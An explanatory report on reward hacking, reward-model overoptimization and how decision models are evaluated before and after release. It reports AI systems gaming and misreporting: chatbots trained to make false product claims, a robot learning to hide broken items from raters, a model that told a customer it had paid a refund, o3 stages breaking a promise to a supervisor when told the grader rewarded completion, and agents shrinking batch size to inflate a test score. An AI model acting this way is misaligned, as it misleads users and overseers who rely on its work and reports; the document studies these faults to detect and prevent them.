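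Suppose a shop's ordering model can place its usual order, a somewhat larger one, or an enormous one that swamps the warehouse. The reward model has learned from ordinary weeks that more stock means fewer empty shelves, so it scores the enormous order highest:

| Order | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.909 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger | 0.090 | 1 | 1 |
| Enormous | 0.001 | 2 | −5 |

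At β = 0.5, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the three reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), here 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and rescales them to 0.558, 0.408 and 0.034. The table compares several values of β:

| β | Probability of enormous order | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
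| 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.339 | 1.24 | −1.13 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 2.00 | −4.98 | 6.86 |

At first, the usual order loses probability mostly to the larger one, which is 90 times as common as the enormous one, and the shop benefits. Later, the enormous order becomes the most likely. The proxy rises throughout, so an engineer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

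Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. A large reward model stood in for human labellers, and smaller reward models were trained on its labels. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the score followed d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning and d(a − bd) for picking the best of n outputs, where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. Picking the best of 512 independent outputs gives a KL divergence of about 5.2, so choosing from a long list of candidates can over-optimise a reward without any further training.

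In these experiments, the KL penalty had an effect similar to early stopping. It did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also show that normally distributed noise in the learned reward would slow the improvement in true reward but never reverse it. The true reward falls only if the learned reward has some other kind of error, such as a badly wrong score for an option that rarely appeared in the training data.

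DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the problem.

More labels allow more optimisation, but the return is poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

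σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of options relevant to a given situation, and σ the spread of true rewards. Once K passes the logarithm, further drift can't raise this ceiling. Doubling the useful K therefore takes roughly the square of the data, for example 100 million comparisons instead of 10,000. Experiments on chat prompts with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape closely. But the theory assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution, which leaves out the rare order that could ruin a business.

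### When does a poor result count as reward hacking?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reserves the term reward hacking for proxies that looked reasonable, excluding those unrelated to the goal, which will obviously fail. To count, a proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes, and optimising the proxy must lead to a lower true reward than that policy achieves.

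The shop meets this definition. Under the reference probabilities, the correlation is about 0.75 because the enormous order is too rare to affect it much. At β = 0.25, the true value is below the untuned policy's 0.085, so the policy is reward hacking. At β = 0.5, the policy is not reward hacking, although the proxy already overstates the benefit.

The definition leads to a different penalty from the one in RLHF, which compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy reaches each situation. They replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/ρ over the trained policy's choices, minus one. In the shop, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises KL from 0.46 to 2.8 and χ² from 2.3 to 117, so χ² penalises the jump in enormous orders far more heavily.

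They tested the penalties in simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, simulated insulin dosing and chat. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better and each row has its own scale. Both penalties use χ²:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
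| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as left |

In chat the two penalties are identical, because an answer doesn't change the next prompt. In the insulin task, however, each dose affects the patient's later glucose. The proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy would. Each dose looks almost normal, but the shortfalls accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions measures only the small difference in each dose.

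*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But engineers have to choose the correlation themselves, because nobody can measure it without knowing the true reward.

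*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activity as an extra input. This raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on a chat benchmark and by 6.3% on summaries. But the updates use no new labels; they treat the output that the reward model already scores highest as the winner and the lowest as the loser. In the shop, this would reinforce the reward model's preference for the enormous order, so an operational system would still need evidence from outside the reward model.

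### Judges who see only part of the situation

Suppose a packing robot sometimes breaks an item. It can leave the box open, so that staff replace the item at a cost of 2, or close the lid, so that a customer receives the broken item at a cost of 6. The rater sees only camera footage and believes that 90% of closed boxes contain an intact item, which is worth 1. A closed box therefore looks worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, whatever is inside. The robot can also hold an intact item up to the camera before packing it, which wastes time worth 0.3:

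| Behaviour | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Pack an intact item and close the lid | 1 | 0.3 |
| Show an intact item to the camera, then pack it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave a broken item in an open box | −2 | −2 |
| Close the lid on a broken item | −6 | 0.3 |

Training on this rater's choices teaches the robot to hide broken items and show off intact ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) defines both faults formally by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if people overestimate its results by more on average than they do the best policy's, and its results look better to them. It shows *overjustification* if people underestimate its results by less, but its actual results are worse. If each course of events always produces the same observations, and neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best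 is optimal by the other's standard, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults. The same result holds for DPO.

A more suspicious rater, who thought that more than three in seven closed boxes hid a breakage, would rate an open box above a closed one. But suspicion would also make an honestly packed box look worse and strengthen the incentive to show off.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct for the rater's beliefs during training. In four toy cases where ordinary RLHF failed, the correction produced the best policy in three, one of them by luck. The correction can't work in general, because the labels may not contain the missing information. Here we can infer from the labels only that 0.9 times the value of an intact item plus 0.1 times the value of a broken one is 0.3. An intact item could be worth 1 and a broken one −6, but they could also be worth 0 and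 3, which would make delivering broken items the goal.

Showing raters the outcome has better support. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. The researchers then had 200 people use the chatbots to shop for products with hidden features:

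| Result for human shoppers | Immediate ratings | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, at most 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that a television had 8K resolution. People liked both chatbots equally until they found out what they had bought.

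Chatbots that browse the web already work partly out of their users' sight. An operational system can do so for months, and it may also write the logs and messages that people use to judge it. For example, a model running a simulated vending business told a customer it had paid a refund. But an operator can often wait for the real outcome instead of simulating one.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

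A model can also adapt to whoever scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike when the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

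They applied this to stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The late-stage model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later stages also tended to follow the grader's preferences more, on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use.

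This matters for the language models that run shops or write advertisements, though Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. It has little bearing on a demand forecaster or a heating controller, which can exploit a faulty reward without representing a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives the example of a coding model that always skips difficult tests out of habit. A feed that has learned to favour long videos seems closer to that case. The method changes beliefs through documents, so it can't be used on a model that doesn't read. A driving model might still learn to behave differently in its simulator, but engineers would have to test for that by changing its sensor inputs.

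### Predictions that change what they predict

The reward can also go wrong after release, because the model affects the data it learns from next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use, and define the *performative risk* as

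PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

Engineers usually retrain a model on data that the previous model produced. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Retraining reliably leads to such a model if the loss function curves steeply enough and small changes to the model change the data only a little. Otherwise, the model may keep changing with each round of retraining.

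A model can be stable under retraining and still be bad. Suppose customers want 100 cases of water every week, but the model forecasts 60 and the shop orders 60. It sells 60, so the forecast looks perfect and retraining changes nothing. Any forecast from 0 to 100 would have zero error for the same reason, including a forecast of 0, which leaves the shop with no water to sell.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a similar loop for watch time. A video with a high prediction gets a prominent place and therefore more viewing. If q is the video's quality and f the current prediction, the next prediction is

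(a·q + b·f) / (1 + δ),

where a is the influence of quality, b the influence of the prediction itself, and δ a penalty on large predictions that the engineers choose.

Take two videos, and suppose that B deserves one more second of viewing than A, but a lucky start gives A a predicted lead of three seconds. With a = 1, each retraining turns A's lead into (b × lead − 1)/(1 + δ):

| Retraining | Weak feedback (b = 0.5, δ = 0) | Strong feedback (b = 1.5, δ = 0) | Strong feedback with penalty (b = 1.5, δ = 1) |
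|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −1.7 | 7.1 | −0.4 |

With weak feedback, the better video, B, takes the lead after two rounds. With strong feedback, the worse video, A, extends its lead, and on a real feed that would continue until A filled every slot. B would have won even with strong feedback if A had started less than two seconds ahead, so the result depends on luck at the start. The penalty restores the right order because it makes the effect of the starting lead shrink each round. Hardt proves that this works for any positive b whenever δ > b − 1.

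Engineers can estimate b from two successive retrainings if nothing else has changed. In the middle column, the lead grows by 0.5 and then by 0.75, a ratio of 1.5. However, these results come from a simplified model, and the penalty has not been tested on a live feed. The rule also assumes that every video keeps producing data. If the feed stops showing B, retraining cannot reveal that B was better. The same problem applies to new videos, which the feed has not yet shown.

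Chatbots face a similar loop when their text ends up in later training data. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), retraining such models still stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough. An operational model changes the outcomes as well as the record of them, so the bank's customer actually defaults and the customers who found no water have actually gone elsewhere.

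### Changing the person

A model can raise some rewards by changing what people want. Suppose a viewer gets 5 points of satisfaction a day from repair guides and 3 from videos of quarrels. After ten days of quarrels, the viewer's tastes change, and quarrels give 8 points a day and guides only 2. Over the first ten days, guides would total 50 points and quarrels 30. From the seventeenth day on, quarrels have the higher total, so a model that maximises satisfaction over a month scores higher by changing the viewer's tastes.

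Whether this is bad depends on whose preferences count. Over 30 days the totals are:

| Judged by | Guides | Quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's original tastes | 150 | 90 |
| The viewer's tastes at each moment | 150 | 190 |
| The tastes of a viewer who has come to like quarrels | 60 | 240 |

Judging a feed by its user's original tastes would count against it for teaching that person to enjoy opera, even though the standard seems safe. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such standards in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) and found that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they had proposed comparing how users' preferences change with and without the recommender. In simulations, penalizing larger shifts prevented manipulation while the recommender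 still kept users engaged.

There is less evidence from real people. The shopping chatbot changed what customers expected of a product, not their tastes. Expectations are easier to change in one conversation, and the error is easier to prove because the product either has the feature or doesn't. A chatbot that someone talks to every day could affect tastes too, but a feed does so without making an argument that the person could reject. Many of the feeds and shops that use preference training score one view or purchase at a time, which doesn't directly reward the model for changing tastes over time. That protection is weaker if the company then chooses between versions by how much people use them after several months.

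### People who supply no labels

Let u be the benefit to the labellers and v the benefit to everyone else. Training on perfect labels maximises u, but the total effect is u + v, and collecting more labels from the same people does not reveal v.

A traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues shows how some people can lose out while the reward rises. A few self-driving cars shared a motorway with human drivers and were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. They learned to block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the drivers waiting to join never got on. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100 cars travel at 60 kilometres an hour and 10 joining cars travel at 30, the average is about 57. If those 10 stand still and the other 100 speed up to 90, the average rises to about 82.

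The average speed includes the blocked drivers, but they still lose out. A driver's speed can't fall below zero, however long the wait, so there is a limit to how much each blocked driver can lower the average. A retailer's reward may have a similar limit if it counts each cancelled order as one event, whether the supplier loses a day's work or the whole business.

A chatbot can also harm outsiders, for instance with a false accusation, but usually only after a reader repeats it or acts on it. The policy blocked the drivers directly, without a person acting on its output first, and they had no way to signal to it that they were waiting.

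The penalty on situations and actions did protect them. The true reward in this task was the negative of total commuting time, and the penalised policy roughly halved the losses of the human-like reference policy instead of multiplying them by 25. The penalty worked because human drivers rarely stop permanently on a slip road. It doesn't protect outsiders if the reference policy already treats them badly. If the retailer's old system cancelled orders at a day's notice, a model that stays close to it will also cancel orders at a day's notice.

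## How can a decision model be checked before and after release?

A reward can rise in offline tests without any effect on customers. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that generates product recommendations for a large online shop. The reward came from the shop's existing ranking model, which predicts clicks. The ranking model scored a clicked product above an unclicked one about 76% of the time, a respectable result for a preference test.

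The table shows the state of each model at the end of training:

| Training | Predicted click score | User's next product in top ten | Outputs matching no product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| GRPO | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and imitation | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, first condition only | 0.235 | 11.48% | 0.31% |

Combining GRPO with imitation raised the predicted click score by 21%, but the model was hardly any better at predicting what users chose next. In a live test from 1 to 15 March, product-page views, click rate and time spent changed by −0.09% to +0.14%, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, users saw and clicked a slightly wider range of product categories.

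The reward model had learned from products the old system chose to show, so it was less reliable on the unfamiliar products the new model generated. When it re-ranked 50 candidates per user, the product the user chose next moved up by only half a place on average, and with 128 candidates it moved down slightly. Held-out pairs from the old system's records can't reveal this weakness because they contain the same familiar products.

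The revised method, AdaGRPO, trains the policy to imitate past choices on every example but adds GRPO only when two conditions hold. First, the policy must rank the user's next product outside its top third, so that it still has something to learn. Second, the reward model must rank that product in its top third and five products generated for other users in its bottom tenth. With both conditions, the next product appeared in the top ten 11.63% of the time.

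In a live test from 24 to 31 March, AdaGRPO raised page views by 0.43%, click rate by 0.27% and time spent by 0.23%, all statistically significant. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two live tests, which ran in different weeks and compared each method with a different version of the shop's system. The results show that AdaGRPO beat the system it replaced, but they don't establish whether it is better than the simpler combination.

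### When the test gets easier

An offline score can also rise because of a flaw in the test. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents at Google that autonomously improves a recommendation model. The agents propose a change, write the code, train the model and keep the change if the offline score rises.

In one session, the agents cut the batch size, the number of examples the model processes at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000. The score measured how well the model picked out each user's item from the others in the same batch, so smaller batches made the task easier. Guessing puts the right item in the top 50 0.6% of the time with 8,000 candidates and 5% with 1,000. A person noticed and reversed the change. Testing every version on the same fixed set of candidates would have prevented the problem.

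Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Coding*, found another flaw at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. Their test ranked the right image by counting how many others scored strictly higher, so ties didn't count against it. An edit that made the model represent images almost identically therefore raised the share of right images that ranked in the top ten from 62.6% to 63.9%. The engineers fixed this by ranking tied images ahead of the right one.

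Offline scores are still useful for choosing what to test next. The best design from 41 experiments in *RecEvolve* raised the main offline score by about 20%, and reported user satisfaction then rose by 3.77% in a live test.

### Replaying old decisions

Engineers can use an old policy's records to estimate how a new policy would perform, provided that the old policy chose partly at random and they know its probabilities. Inverse-propensity weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by

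w = π(a|x) / μ(a|x),

where π is the new policy and μ is the old one, then averages the results. Actions that the new policy would take more often count for more.

Suppose a feed showed a video of a quarrel 95% of the time and a repair guide 5% of the time. In 1,000 requests, 190 of the 950 people shown the quarrel watched to the end, as did 20 of the 50 shown the guide. The new policy would show the guide 80% of the time. Each completed view of the guide then has a weight of 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each completed view of the quarrel has a weight of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. The estimated completion rate is

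(190 × 0.21 + 20 × 16) / 1,000 = 0.36,

compared with 0.21 under the old policy.

This method is right on average, but here the estimate depends almost entirely on 50 people. If 25 of them had finished the guide instead of 20, the estimate would have been 0.44. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.50. With 1,000 live requests under the new policy, the interval would be about 0.33 to 0.39. Replay would need about 22 times as much data to be equally precise.

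Engineers often cap the weights to make estimates more stable. With a cap of 5, the estimate here falls to 0.14, which makes the better policy look worse than the old one. Sequences of decisions are harder to evaluate than single decisions because the weights multiply. Ten showings of the guide in a row would have a weight of 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. Reweighting also can't evaluate an action the old policy never took, because the records contain no examples of it. Sales forecasts are easier to replay because the sales figures are the same whichever forecast the engineers test, except on days when the shelf ran empty.

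Replay can show that a new policy would do worse on a recorded outcome, but it can't detect regret that began after the records ended or losses to people who aren't in the records.

### Letting the model's mistakes accumulate

Replaying a recorded drive is an open-loop test because the model always receives what the human driver saw, regardless of what it planned a moment earlier. Having raters score planned paths is also an open-loop test.

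An open-loop test, which starts each second from the human's position, can hide how errors build up. Suppose model A drifts 0.1 metres from the right path each second and handles unfamiliar positions badly, so any existing error grows by 20% a second. Model B drifts 0.2 metres a second but halves any existing error each second. A looks twice as accurate in the open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, however, A is 2.6 metres off after ten seconds, probably in the next lane, while B is never more than 0.4 metres off.

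Closed-loop tests can also reveal harm to outsiders if the simulator includes those outsiders. In the traffic simulation described earlier, researchers could discover the blocked drivers only because they simulated the slip roads. The result also depends on how the simulated people behave. If a simulated cyclist always brakes in time, a car that cuts in looks safe. Simulators can also miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a simulated year of stock orders won't show any supplier bankruptcies unless the simulator allows suppliers to go bankrupt.

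### Simulated users

Language models can play the users of a recommender. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, built a mock film site where a language model with a user profile and a memory sees posters and descriptions, then clicks, watches, rates or leaves. Each action uses up some of a limited energy budget. The researchers compared five recommenders, including these three:

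| Recommender | Clicks, GPT-4o | Clicks, GPT-4o-mini | Clicks, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random films | 23% | 9% | 29% |
| Popular films | 31% | 19% | 45% |
| DeepFM, a neural network | 45% | 29% | 54% |

All three language models used as simulated users ranked the five recommenders in the same order, but their click rates differed too much for any of them to be used to forecast real clicks. Zhang and colleagues checked the order against recorded user data, without a live A/B test, and one of their two measures reversed the top two recommenders. Simulated users can therefore help eliminate poor recommenders, but they are unlikely to detect the changes of a few tenths of a per cent that platforms look for.

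Simulated users are also poorly suited to finding harm that develops slowly. A simulated user who runs out of energy leaves the site, but doesn't lose sleep or look back a month later and regret the time spent there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out the influence of friends and social media, and that language models can hallucinate or repeat themselves.

### Blind trials with real robots

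For robots, people can compare two policies without knowing which is which. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised such trials at seven institutions in *RoboArena*. An evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator then scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which was better and explained why. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or more confidently.

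The researchers extended the Bradley–Terry formula to account for task difficulty. If one policy's ability is 1 and the other's is 0, there is a 37% chance that the better one succeeds and the other fails on a task of difficulty 0, but only a 5% chance on a task of difficulty 4. A tie on a very hard task is therefore weak evidence that two policies are equally good.

To check the rankings, evaluators also ran all seven policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total. The ranking from 612 blind comparisons matched these full results better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the full results came from the same tasks as the blind comparisons, which gave the comparisons an advantage over the conventional test.

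Blind trials can reveal clumsy or failed movements that a simulator might miss, but a few minutes with a robot won't show whether its motors wear out early. The evaluator is the only judge, so the result reflects a bystander's interests only if the evaluator considers them. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena used a single type of robot, and that free choice of tasks makes it hard to vary one factor at a time. Atreya and colleagues warn that developers could over-optimise for the ranking, and say they did not test whether dishonest evaluators could distort it.

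### A/B tests and holdout groups

A/B tests measure real behaviour, but engineers still have to choose what to count. Hou and colleagues picked six edited versions of a Pinterest image-search model based on their offline scores, then tested them live for about a week, with around ten million users per group. All six increased the number of images that users opened for a closer look, but five reduced the number that users saved. When the engineers selected versions for saves instead, saves rose by 8.4–10.7%, while long clicks fell by 15–25%.

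These figures cover only the images that the edited model supplied. That model also took views from Pinterest's other search models, so the gain for the whole site was presumably smaller.

The two groups in a test can also compete for the same limited supply. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 cases, and half the shops it supplies switch to a more aggressive ordering model. If those shops get 600 cases and the others get 400, the new model appears to increase supply by 50%. Once every shop uses it, the advantage disappears because they are still sharing 1,000 cases. Assigning whole warehouses to one version or the other avoids this mistake.

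Harm to outsiders is harder to detect when comparing two versions of a model, because outsiders aren't assigned to either version. A cyclist may meet cars running both versions of a driving model on the same morning. Satisfaction surveys don't detect this harm, since they go to users. A company would have to assign versions by city and record what happens to people outside the cars, such as near misses with cyclists.

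Detecting slow harm requires a longer comparison. A holdout group is a small random share of users who stay on the old system for months or years after everyone else switches. Suppose a new feed raises time in the app by 1% in its first week, but the effect falls by 0.05 percentage points a week as people tire of it. A two-week test would show a gain of about 1%. The gain would be gone after 20 weeks, and a year after the first week, users would spend 1.6% less time in the app than the holdout group. Facebook's experiment with content scores ran for two years, long enough to show that removing the scores had made users less active.

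Holdout groups have weaknesses too. If people who dislike the new feed leave the app, comparing only the users who remain will make it look better than it is, so engineers have to count everyone they originally assigned. The new feed may also change what the holdout group sees. If it favours longer videos and creators start making them, those videos will appear in the old feed too, and the comparison will miss any harm they cause.

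### Staged authority

No test before release covers everything, so an operator can give a system authority gradually. In *RoboArena*, a trained evaluator watched each new policy, ready to intervene, before anyone else tested it. Utah is taking a similar approach in its pilot of Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments. Nothing indicates that Nolla trained the system on preferences, so the pilot is relevant only as an example of how to release one.

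*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The system then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them daily. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that this second stage continues up to the 500th patient. After that, physicians check a sample every week. The system therefore gives advice in the first stage and makes operational decisions in the second and third.

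At every stage, the system may treat only adults, may not treat severe acne, and may choose only from approved topical treatments. The pilot ends after a year. Utah Department of Commerce's *AGREEMENT BETWEEN THE OFFICE OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE POLICY* (2026) also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, which gives the company a reason to look for errors.

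The early stages can detect common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none in 500 patients, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

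Checking only a sample of decisions is weaker still. In an earlier Utah pilot for renewing prescriptions, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At that 10% rate, a single bad prescription has a 90% chance of going unchecked, and ten bad ones have a 35% chance of all going unchecked. A plan for loosening supervision should therefore also specify which errors would bring back full review.

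Physicians who review a prescription within a day can judge whether it was reasonable, but not whether the patient's skin will improve. They are even less likely to notice harm to people who never used the app. If the approved treatments include antibiotics, for example, thousands of individually reasonable prescriptions could together increase antibiotic resistance.
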